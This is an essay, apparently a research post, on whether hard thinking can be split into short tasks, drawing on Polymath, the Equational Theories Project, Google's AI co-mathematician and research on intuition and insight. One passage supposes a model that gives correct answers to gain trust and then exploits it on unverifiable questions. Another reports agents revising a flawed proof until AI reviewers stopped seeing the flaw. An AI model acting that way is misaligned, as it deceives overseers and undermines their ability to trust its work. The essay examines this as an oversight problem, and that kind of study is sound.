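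Zhang's method uses sets of whole numbers such as 0, 2 and 6. The numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 might all be prime for infinitely many n. This can't happen with 0, 2 and 4, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that for any set of 3,500,000 numbers with no such obstacle, adding n to each number gives at least two primes for infinitely many n. These primes can't be further apart than the largest and smallest numbers in the set. The participants could therefore lower the bound by proving the result for smaller sets or by finding sets whose numbers are closer together.

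*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects several participants' recollections under the project's pseudonym. Tao describes a "factory production line" with five groups. Two groups improved different estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined these estimates. A fourth used the combined estimate to work out k, how many numbers the set needed, and a fifth looked for the narrowest suitable set of k numbers. When one group made progress, the next could update its result, and for several weeks the bound fell almost daily. After three months, k had dropped to 632 and the bound to 4,680.

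Only a single number connected the fifth group's work to the rest of the project. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later commented on OpenAI's manuscripts, joined that group although Zhang's techniques were well outside his main field. He saw its task as an essentially self-contained problem of a kind he had experience with. The final paper was 163 pages long, and Tao wrote that nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Some of the work could also be done in short sessions, and Tao recalled that ten minutes could be enough to set a new record.

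These are the strongest evidence in the Polymath records for the factored cognition hypothesis. But the division of labor came from Zhang's proof, which already had separate parts. The participants also kept learning about each other's parts. Wouter Castryck, who worked in the fifth group, gradually picked up the rest of the proof from the blog, though not every detail. Sutherland spent most of his summer on the project and gave some of the credit to a leader who could see the whole picture. Kowalski checked the entire paper line by line. He suspected that a paper of this length could have serious errors if its authors worked independently without someone like Tao to guide them.

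The next large advance came from outside the project. As the participants were finishing their paper, James Maynard, a young mathematician at Oxford, lowered the bound to 600. He had read some of the Polymath posts but mostly tried out ideas alone. He went back to an approach from several months earlier and saw how to get past the obstacle that had stopped him. Tao was independently reaching similar conclusions. Maynard's method didn't need the new estimates that three of the five groups had worked on. He then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound to 246 after about eight months.

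The production line had reduced Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000 by improving each part of his plan. Someone who is asked to improve an estimate can't easily discover that it is unnecessary. Maynard and Tao could see this because they had thought about the whole problem for months.

The main contributors to the Polymath projects had years of training, and most of them followed the whole discussion. A ten-minute contribution from one of them relies on far more context than anyone can acquire in ten minutes. The projects are therefore much weaker evidence for the hypothesis than their short comments make them seem.

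### Twenty-two million questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, split its work into far more independent pieces. It concerned magmas, which are sets with a single operation, ◇, that combines any two members into one. A law is an equation that holds for all members, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The goal was to determine which laws imply which others. For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't imply x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. If ◇ takes the average of two numbers, their order makes no difference, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2.

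There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are

4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

possible implications between two different laws. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than fifty contributors and their software settled all of them by April 14, 2025. They formalized direct proofs in Lean for only 597,582 cases, fewer than 3 percent. The rest followed from these, for instance because a law that implies a second law also implies whatever the second one implies. A single counterexample can also settle thousands of questions. With 524 tiny magmas of at most four members each, a computer search refuted 13.6 million implications in 165 processor-hours.

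Organizers posted tasks online, and a contributor could claim one by leaving a comment. Software kept two people from having the same task. Lean checked the proofs they sent in, so strangers could work together without trusting each other's mathematics. Contributors needed little more than a general familiarity with abstract algebra, and they could work on a few implications with one technique without understanding the techniques others used.

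However, Tao and his colleagues had chosen the problem because it suited this way of working. It was also more a collection of millions of questions than one hard question. Most of the questions were easy, but perhaps two dozen needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months to settle and formalize, and its proof is more than 4,000 lines of Lean. Even for this problem, Bolan and colleagues stress that the maintainers had to understand the big picture and much of the mathematics.

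They also list what made the project easy to divide, and much of the list applies to Polymath8. Both projects had a clear goal and a number that measured progress. Partial improvements were useful in both, whereas half a proof of a single theorem may be useless. Results were also short to state and fairly easy to check. Few open problems have all of these properties, and someone has to understand a problem well to tell whether it has them.

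### Plans that somebody writes first

Mathematicians can also divide up the work of turning a known proof into a formal one. The usual tool is a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into definitions and small lemmas, sketches a proof of each lemma, and shows which items depend on which. Software links each item to its Lean version and tracks which are finished.

Tao organized the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture by posting lists of open tasks for volunteers to claim and keeping track of who was doing what. The conjecture, which had already been proved, is about sets that grow surprisingly little when you add their members to each other. Before much of this work could start, the participants had to put significant effort into deciding how to express the entropy theory used in the proof.

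In Harth's example, the proof that there are infinitely many primes, one volunteer could prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and another that none of the primes on a list divides their product plus 1. Neither has to think of adding 1, because the blueprint supplies that idea. A successful blueprint is therefore evidence that a good tree exists for a known proof, but not that the workers could have found it. The Equational Theories Project couldn't begin with a blueprint because nobody had proofs for most of its questions yet.

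The classification of finite simple groups is the most famous proof with many authors. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians worked out the complete list in several hundred papers totaling more than 10,000 pages. Gowers gave the classification as an example of a problem that lends itself to a huge collaboration. But it also had a planner, Daniel Gorenstein, who laid out a program of 16 steps for finishing the proof in 1972. Specialists spent years on individual steps.

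Probably no one has ever understood the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in detail. Experts know the strategy and some of the parts, and they trust colleagues for the rest. In 1983, Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, although one large case still lacked a full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,000 pages. The classification shows that people can together produce a proof too large for any one of them to understand, though with some loss of reliability. It provides very little evidence about working in small contexts, because the contributors weren't limited to 15-minute steps.

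### Proofs and understanding

Even if a tree of workers could produce such proofs, some mathematicians would say that this wasn't enough. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, not just by accumulating proofs. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field because they thought he was about to finish it. Thurston concluded that he had given them theorems without the ways of thinking that had led to them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he tried harder to share his ways of thinking too, and many others built on his ideas.

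By this standard a tree could return a correct proof and still fail, since all its workers leave after 15 minutes and none of them understands the result. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that understanding may matter only as a means to further results. If the tree can keep proving new theorems, its workers' lack of understanding doesn't count against the hypothesis. Anyone who wants to understand a proof can ask the tree for an explanation.

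This reply works well when people want only the answer to a single question, but less well for a long research program, where ideas picked up while working on one result often help people find the next. In the Equational Theories Project, for example, participants developed a sophisticated theory of one law before they found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for their purpose. Bolan and colleagues say that they would never have found these arguments if the counterexamples had come first. They also suspect that they missed some more interesting proofs by using automated provers so early. A tree that only collects answers would routinely miss such ideas, so it would also need workers who notice when an idea the current question doesn't need is worth keeping.

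### Google's AI co-mathematician

Some AI systems now divide mathematical research among several agents. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google built for professional mathematicians. A project coordinator agent first agrees with the user on a research question and a list of goals. It then opens parallel workstreams, each with its own coordinator, which can assign other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. AI reviewers must approve each workstream's report before it counts as finished.

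This resembles Ought's tree, but the agents aren't isolated. They write to a shared file system, send each other messages, and keep a record of failed attempts. The same reviewers continue from one round to the next, and the user can step in at any time.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. You can describe a group by a list of rules, and the problem is whether every finite group has a list in which each rule is needed to keep the group finite. The system set up one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. A reviewer in a workstream that had been collecting lists without the property noticed a method that could prove the conjecture. Another review exposed a gap in the resulting proof, and when Lackenby read the criticism, he realized he knew how to fill it. So the work didn't stay divided into proving and disproving, and the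 last step took an expert who had read the whole argument.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the system on the original Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google built it on, had scored 19 percent. The system solved three problems that no other system had solved, but failed on two that others had.

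The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from dividing the work. The system also had up to 48 hours per problem, its own tools for searching papers and running code, and no limit on how much text it could generate, though Epoch normally sets one. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel branches, the reviews and the tools together. To measure the effect of splitting alone, someone would have to give the same model the same tools and the same amount of computation in one long context.

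Their own examples suggest that dividing the work sometimes helps. On a combinatorics problem from Google's internal tests, the system developed the theory and the code in separate workstreams. Reviewers found errors in the theory similar to those the undivided models had made, and the system corrected them. On a tiling problem, however, the advantage came mainly from being able to write and test a longer program.

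Review could also make matters worse. Sometimes an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument and kept revising it until the reviewers no longer saw the flaw. This closely resembles the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found among human debaters. In other cases, agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that anyone can plan such research in advance, because "discovering the correct sequence of steps is synonymous with solving the problem itself."

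## Intuition and tacit knowledge

Researchers at Google doubted that anyone can plan the steps of mathematical research in advance. Many experts can't list their steps even afterwards. A chess master sees a good move, or a nurse notices that a baby is getting sick, without being able to say exactly how. If hard thinking depends on processes like these, it is unclear how to divide it among workers who exchange only written questions and answers.

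A primitive is a mental operation whose result a person is aware of but whose workings she can't observe. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in skilled performance but that its holder can't fully put into words. The two often occur together, and people call some of the results intuition:

- Someone who catches a ball has somehow worked out where it will come down. That is a primitive, and her knowledge is tacit, but few people would call it intuition because catching a ball doesn't seem to need an explanation.
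- Someone who reads 8 × 5 and thinks "40" has also used a primitive. But she can justify the answer by adding up five eights, so she wouldn't call it intuition either.
- A chess master who feels that a position is lost is using a primitive and tacit knowledge, and she would call it intuition. If she then finds the line of play that wins for her opponent, she will point to that instead.

Harth discusses similar cases in *Intuition*, which borrows the word "primitive" from TurnTrout. He concludes that most steps in any kind of thinking are hidden, and that people say "intuition" when they can't explain the result afterwards. On this view, intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. If he is right, the problem is not limited to geniuses.

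### The argument from skill

The objection to factored cognition goes like this:

1. Experts reach many of their answers by processes they can't put into words.
2. A tree can use only steps that somebody has put into words.
3. So a tree can't do what experts do.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a well-known case for the first premise in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may ride well with a completely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance. We recognize a friend at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only in a film that showed him walking.

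Polanyi also thought that taking a skill apart can damage it. We rely on the details while we attend to the whole, and a detail looks different when we attend to it alone. If you say the word "table" twenty times and listen closely to the sound, the meaning fades. This suggests that a worker who sees only one symptom may miss what a doctor sees in the whole patient. Polanyi accepted that studying the parts can help a learner, but only if she puts them back together, which can't be fully taught through instructions.

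The philosopher Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he can't tell which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too. Ryle argued more generally that if every intelligent act required somebody to consider a rule intelligently first, considering that rule would require considering another one first, and nobody could ever begin.

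Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of symbolic AI, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, turned the idea into a theory of learning. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they argue that beginners follow rules about features that anyone can recognize. A learner driver might shift into second gear when the speedometer reads 10, for example, which stalls the car on a steep hill. With experience, people come to see whole situations, a change the brothers describe as recognition going from "decomposed" to "holistic." Eventually the situation prompts the right response. On this view, a tree of people following explicit steps would perform like a beginner, however large it was.

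The theory is probably too simple. According to Akarinohon's *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, the researchers Gobet and Chassy object that there is no evidence for distinct stages, and that experts often reason slowly, as when chess players look several moves ahead. But the first premise depends only on the fact that experts often can't say how they know something, which few people dispute.

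### Ramanujan and the street in Louvain

On a podcast, Shah illustrated the worry with Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of them new. The example comes from a puzzle about a street in the Belgian town of Louvain. Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* traces the puzzle to the December 1914 issue of *The Strand Magazine*. P. C. Mahalanobis, a fellow student at Cambridge, solved it in a few minutes by trial and error and then read it to Ramanujan, who was cooking.

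In Quanta Magazine's (2016) version, a street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house.

Let n be the number of houses and x the number of the house. Then

1 + 2 + … + (x − 1) = (x + 1) + (x + 2) + … + n.

Adding 1 + 2 + … + x to both sides turns the left side into x² and the right side into the sum of all the house numbers:

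x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

8x² + 1 = 4n² + 4n + 1 = (2n + 1)².

If a stands for 2n + 1, this becomes

a² − 8x² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, a type of equation for which mathematicians want only whole-number solutions. Dividing by x² shows that (a/x)² is 8 + 1/x², so a/x has to be slightly larger than √8. A continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, supplies very good approximations:

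√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …)))).

Flying Colours Maths lists the fractions you get by cutting it off at successive points: 2/1, 3/1, 14/5, 17/6, 82/29, 99/35, 478/169 and 577/204. Every second fraction is a little too large, and these larger fractions solve the equation.

| a/x | Houses in the street, n = (a − 1)/2 | House number, x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/6 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/35 | 49 | 35 |
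| 577/204 | 288 | 204 |

The street has 288 houses and the answer is number 204, with the house numbers on each side adding up to 20,706. The next smaller solution, a street of 49 houses, is just too short, and the next larger, with 1,681 houses, is too long.

Ramanujan kept stirring his pan and dictated a continued fraction that gave the answer for this street and all longer ones. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He asked himself which one, and "then the answer came to my mind." It isn't clear which continued fraction he dictated. The one above works, and so does 6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)), whose successive values 6, 35/6 and 204/35 have the house numbers as numerators.

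Shah said this didn't sound very decomposable and seemed to require "magic flashes of intuition." Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether HCH could know everything that an AI theorem-prover reasoning like Ramanujan would know. Zhu accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, because later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he sees no reason to think such steps could have generated the results. As far as he knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

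The puzzle itself is weak evidence for this, because a tree could solve it easily. The first worker could give each street length n from 50 to 500 to a different worker, 451 in all, and ask whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only the worker with 288 would say yes, since 41,616 is 204². A tree could also find the general solution by writing out the steps Ramanujan skipped, because mathematicians had known since the 18th century how to solve Pell equations with continued fractions.

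Ramanujan's original discoveries are a much harder case. He had no list of candidates to try, and Hardy, his colleague at Cambridge, said that one elaborate continued fraction had defeated him completely. Understanding the discoveries could also take a long time. In 2011 and 2012, researchers were still finding that brief remarks in his notes about "simple properties" contained deep results that nobody had suspected. Verifying can therefore take many decades, but Zhu's distinction between verifying and generating still seems right.

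### What workers have to put into words

The second premise of the objection is too strong. Workers have to put their questions and replies into words, but not the thinking in between. A dermatologist who is shown a photograph of a mole and asked "Does this look dangerous?" can answer "yes" without knowing how she can tell. The tree can therefore use any intuition that at least one of its workers has.

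Ryle's regress explains why a tree needs workers with intuitions. In an example he took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gets him to accept a further statement, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil adds this statement to the premises but still doesn't see the connection. Harth's explanations contain a statement of this kind, so they work only for a judge who can simply see that a step is right. Hertzberg (2023) concludes more generally in *Acting Automatically* that people must be able to use some skills without following instructions.

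Philosophers still argue about Ryle's claim that knowing how isn't a kind of knowing facts. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* is that people can use a fact without first contemplating it, as when they turn a doorknob to leave a room. Another, from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, compares knowing how to do something with having a computer program that breaks the task down into operations the machine can already perform. The hypothesis doesn't depend on whether Ryle was right, because on either view instructions have to end in something their reader can already do.

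Short time limits aren't necessarily a problem for intuition either. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games. Dreyfus presents this as evidence that experts don't need to analyze. It also suggests that expert judgment can fit into a very small workspace. Forty masters who each played one move of a game, seeing only the current position, would probably play well, because the board contains nearly everything that matters.

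But the question has to reach the worker in a form that her intuition can use. Herbert Simon, who came up with the watchmaker parable, studied this in chess with the psychologist William Chase. For *Perception in Chess* (1973), they showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master was no better than the others. In most later experiments, strong players did keep a small advantage on random boards. The master did better on real positions because he recognized familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a unit, not because he had a better memory in general.

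A decomposition can easily break up such groups. A master who sees only one corner of the board, or a list of statistics about it, would lose much of her skill. Rewording a question can do similar damage. In a 1972 experiment that Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite, 24 people saw four envelopes: one sealed, one unsealed, one with a fivepenny stamp and one with a fourpenny stamp. They had to say which ones they needed to turn over to test the rule that every sealed letter has a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with the fourpenny stamp. Only seven solved the same logical problem when it was about arbitrary symbols. So a worker who puts a familiar problem into neutral terms before passing it on may remove what would have let the next worker solve it.

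### Where new intuitions come from

None of this resolves Harth's own worry. People can't split their primitives any further, so a tree has to either help its workers form new ones or get by with those they already have. New primitives usually come from talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field. He thinks it is probably not literally true, but he considers anything in that range impossible for a tree. Ten thousand hours is the total working time of 40,000 workers with 15 minutes each, none of whom would stay long enough to become an expert.

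Research on expertise supports him. Daniel Kahneman was famous for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of firefighters and other experts. They set out to explore their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they say that a person can develop skilled intuition only if the situation contains reliable cues and the person has enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander who has seen many burning buildings meets both conditions. A stock trader doesn't meet the first, because if public information could predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it.

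Workers in a tree don't meet the second condition. A worker who judges whether a building is about to collapse leaves before finding out whether it did. Other workers could record the outcome for her successors, but reading about a thousand buildings isn't the same as having seen them. The readers would be like Ryle's chess player, who knew all the maxims but played badly. Kahneman and Klein report an estimate that chess masters can immediately recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

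This limit matters little for questions within the workers' expertise, but a great deal for subjects in which nobody is yet an expert and for overseeing an AI system that has learned patterns no person knows.

### What it costs to replace an intuition

The simplest remedy is to use experts as workers. Harth agrees that this gives the tree a respectable set of primitives, but says the set can't grow much. Using experts also makes the tree harder to oversee, since nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a judgment like "this looks dangerous."

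The worker who receives such a judgment can't rely on the expert's confidence, either. Kahneman and Klein found that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. A wrong intuition also feels just like a right one. They give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and about half the students at top universities give that answer. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Another worker could catch this mistake in seconds. To check a judgment about a mole or a burning building, she would need to know how often the expert had been right about similar cases.

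Workers can also replace intuition with explicit search, as in the house-number puzzle. Another of Kahneman and Klein's examples asks for a word that goes with "dive," "light" and "rocket." Few people find it quickly, but a tree could give one common word to each of 20,000 workers, and the worker with "sky" would see that it fits. Chess requires much more searching. Kahneman and Klein note that other grandmasters could recognize that Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's ideas were right once somebody led them through the moves, so the main difficulty was finding the ideas. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If a worker could judge one position a minute, covering that many for a single move would take 2.4 billion workers 15 minutes each. Nobody knows what list workers would have to search to make Ramanujan's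 discoveries.

Sometimes researchers can put an intuition into words even when the person who has it can't. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a unit for newborns who could recognize life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and led to a program to teach new nurses the early signs. This weakens the first premise of the objection, because other people may be able to help articulate what an expert can't articulate alone. Ryle thought that one can always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. But the researchers needed nurses who already had the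 skill, and somebody would have to do similar work for every intuition the tree lacked.

A model can also learn an intuition from examples. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that weighted the scores to match that person's judgments as closely as possible. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because a formula, unlike a person, always judges the same information the same way. A worker with no training in psychology could apply one of these formulas in a minute.

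However, Goldberg's result comes from a field where intuition is often poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and court judges among the professionals who tend to perform badly despite their experience. Eleven test scores are also much simpler than a chess position or an unsolved problem in mathematics. Developers would have to train a large model to judge those, and people might understand its judgments no better than they understood Ramanujan's.

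Workers could still use such a model if they checked its record. If it proposed 1,000 theorems and mathematicians proved 990 of them, they could reasonably take the next one seriously before anyone had a proof. But the record covers only claims that people can check. A model with goals of its own might give correct answers to gain people's trust, then exploit that trust on a question they can't check. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest model's.

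To rule this out, the workers would have to know how the model reaches its conclusions. A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover and then reproduce its reasoning. He thought the effort could grow much faster than the size of the original computation, because the workers might first have to develop new theories of why the prover's methods work.

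## Insight after long immersion in a problem

Insight is a sudden change in how someone represents a problem: what they take its parts to be, which moves they consider, and what they would accept as a solution. It happens when people have the wrong picture of a problem, get nowhere with it, and then see it differently. A chess master who spots a good move at a glance is a different case, because she already has the patterns she needs.

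In an old puzzle, a prisoner finds a rope half as long as he needs to climb down from his tower. He divides it in half, ties the two pieces together and escapes. People tend to imagine him cutting the rope across, which adds no length. They solve the puzzle once they imagine him splitting it lengthwise.

The objection to factored cognition is that important insights seem to come to people who have worked on the whole problem for a long time. A worker with 15 minutes hardly has time to get stuck and then find a way forward. If hard problems need insight, and insight needs long immersion by one person, no number of short tasks can replace that person. The doubtful premise is that insight needs long immersion.

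### Poincaré on the omnibus

The best-known evidence is a story the French mathematician Henri Poincaré told in 1908 about work he had done almost 30 years earlier. For 15 days he tried to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist, working at his desk for an hour or two a day. One night, after drinking black coffee, he couldn't sleep, and by morning he had shown that such functions did exist. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus during the trip, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home.

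Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, discussed this story in a 1945 book on mathematical invention and added one of his own. A noise woke him, and he at once saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on. The approach was different from any he had tried. Both men believed that unconscious thinking had continued while they rested.

Such recollections are fairly good evidence of when an idea reached someone's awareness, but poor evidence of what happened before that, since nobody can observe their own unconscious thinking. They are also selective, because people remember the idea that came on the omnibus better than the one that came at the desk, and they rarely publish stories about flashes of insight that turned out to be wrong. Poincaré warned that the feeling of certainty is sometimes misleading.

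Poincaré's 15 days at his desk came to between 15 and 30 hours, or 60 to 120 workspaces of 15 minutes, and a tree could easily have room for that many. But his idea on the omnibus connected two subjects he had in mind at the same time, and a worker who knew only about Fuchsian functions would have had nothing to connect them to. Ideas may also start without words. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Albert Einstein as saying that he very rarely thought in words and tried to express a thought in words afterwards. If a worker's time runs out before she has put such an idea into words, she can't pass it on to the next worker.

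### Getting warmer

In Metcalfe and Wiebe's *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (1987), students worked on school algebra and on insight puzzles like the one about the rope. Every 15 seconds they marked how close they felt to the solution on a line from "cold" to "hot." Among the 39 students with usable ratings, the ratings rose gradually during algebra but rose little on the puzzles until they found the answer.

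The students also couldn't tell which puzzles they would solve. When 48 of them ranked the problems in advance, their rankings correlated with their later success at 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for the puzzles, which is indistinguishable from chance. They expected to solve 59 percent of the puzzles but solved 34 percent. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, the ratings rose more steadily before a wrong answer than before the right one.

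This is a problem for a tree of workers with a limited budget. A worker deciding which branch should get more workers would naturally choose one that reports progress, but on problems like these such reports could be worthless or even misleading. The number of other people who had solved the same puzzle would be a better guide. It predicted a student's success far better than the student's own feeling did, with a correlation of 0.77. But nobody has such a record for an unsolved research problem.

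The ratings don't prove that the thinking itself was sudden, because people might make gradual progress without feeling it.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighboring squares, cover the 62 squares that are left?

They can't. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

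The obvious ways to split this question don't lead to the argument about colors. If one worker takes the left half of the board and another takes the right, each has 31 squares. That is an odd number, so at least one domino has to cross the middle, and the workers must still consider every place it could cross. They could also try every position for the first domino, then every position for the second, and so on. A full chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, so a large tree of workers could search the damaged board completely and correctly report that no covering exists. That search would be hopeless on a board with 100 squares to a side, though the argument about colors would be just as short.

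The tree needs a question like "Is there some property of squares that every domino covers in the same proportion?" After that, the work divides easily. One worker lists a hundred properties of a square, such as its row, its color and its distance from the edge. A hundred others take one property each and check whether every domino covers it in the same proportion and, if so, whether the board has that proportion too. Rows fail the first test, because some dominoes lie in one row and others in two. Color passes the first test but fails the second, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

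Somebody still has to think of looking for such a property. A mathematician who has seen the trick before may do it out of habit, but then she doesn't need an insight. How a worker describes the board matters too. If she passes it on as a list of row and column numbers, the colors are lost. To recover them, the next worker would have to think of adding each square's two numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even.

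### Search among representations

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw thought that creative work was a form of search. In Metcalfe and Wiebe's summary, people can't try every possibility, so they compare where they are with where they want to be and make moves that reduce the difference. The flat ratings are a problem for this account because people who never feel warmer have no sign that a move has reduced the difference.

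Simon answered this in a 1990 study of the chessboard puzzle with Craig Kaplan, where they argued that people also search among representations. The search feels sudden because a wrong representation brings you no closer, and the right one makes the rest quick. People have clues about where to look, such as whatever stays the same across failed attempts. Everyone who places 30 dominoes is left with two squares of the same color. Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the puzzle faster when the squares were labeled "bread" and "butter," which drew attention to the pairs, than when the board was blank.

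This is a version of the view that insight uses the same mental processes as other problem solving. Kiyokawa and Dienes call that view "business-as-usual" in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*. If it is right, a tree can in principle produce insight too. The tree could include meta-questions about what the failures have in common. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, mention a computer model of insight that searches failed attempts for new ideas.

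However, the workers would have to report the right details of their failures. A worker who has tried to cover the board will naturally reply "It didn't work." The clue is which squares were left over, and she has no reason to mention them unless somebody asks. One person who fails ten times in a row sees the leftover squares each time, without first deciding that they matter.

### Ten fresh minds

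Immersion can also keep people stuck. One of Kaplan and Simon's participants, a graduate student in chemical engineering, spent 18 hours on the chessboard puzzle and filled 61 pages with notes without solving it. A defender of the hypothesis can argue that a tree of workers avoids this problem, because each new worker starts without the previous one's habits.

Experiments with matchsticks suggest how much this could help. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, gave 20 students in Hamburg false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The students had up to five minutes to make each equation true by moving one stick. They then solved a second set of equations of the same types.

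| Problem | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A number | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and the plus sign | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The X, which people see as one unit | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign and the usual form of an equation | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |

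The problems were hard because of assumptions the students had learned from arithmetic, such as that you can't turn a plus sign into something else. Once students dropped an assumption, they didn't return to it, even if the experimenters had told them the answer. This slightly supports the hypothesis, because it means a new representation can be passed on in a very short message.

When Knoblich and colleagues repeated the first part with 38 people in Munich, more than half again failed on the last type within five minutes. But a quarter solved it in about 30 seconds. If you gave ten such people 30 seconds each, the chance that at least one would succeed is

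1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

That is the same five minutes of thinking in total, with a much better result. (The fastest quarter in Hamburg took up to 91 seconds, so ten people there would have needed about 15 minutes between them.)

The calculation assumes that the ten people differ, but the workers in Ought's idealized tree are all alike. If the first one takes the plus sign for granted, the other nine will too. Whoever runs the tree has to create variety, by using people with different backgrounds or giving each a different hint. Asking them to list their assumptions may not be enough, because people often don't notice the assumption that is blocking them. Knoblich and colleagues suggest that the mind drops such assumptions in response to persistent failure rather than by deliberate choice, and a fresh worker hasn't had that experience.

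### Why a break helps

Incubation means setting a problem aside and returning to it later. Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* and found that it helps on average. A later meta-analysis of 52 studies, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, puts the average effect on creative tasks at 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, somebody who took a break would beat somebody who didn't about 61 times in 100.

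The implications for a tree depend on why breaks help. *The incubation effect of creative thinking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares four explanations. In two of them, a break helps by drawing attention away from a false assumption or by letting people forget it. A tree can do better by bringing in someone who never had the assumption. In the other two, ideas keep activating each other in memory until something in the surroundings supplies the missing cue, or unconscious thinking continues. Both require a mind that has already taken in the problem and stays with it.

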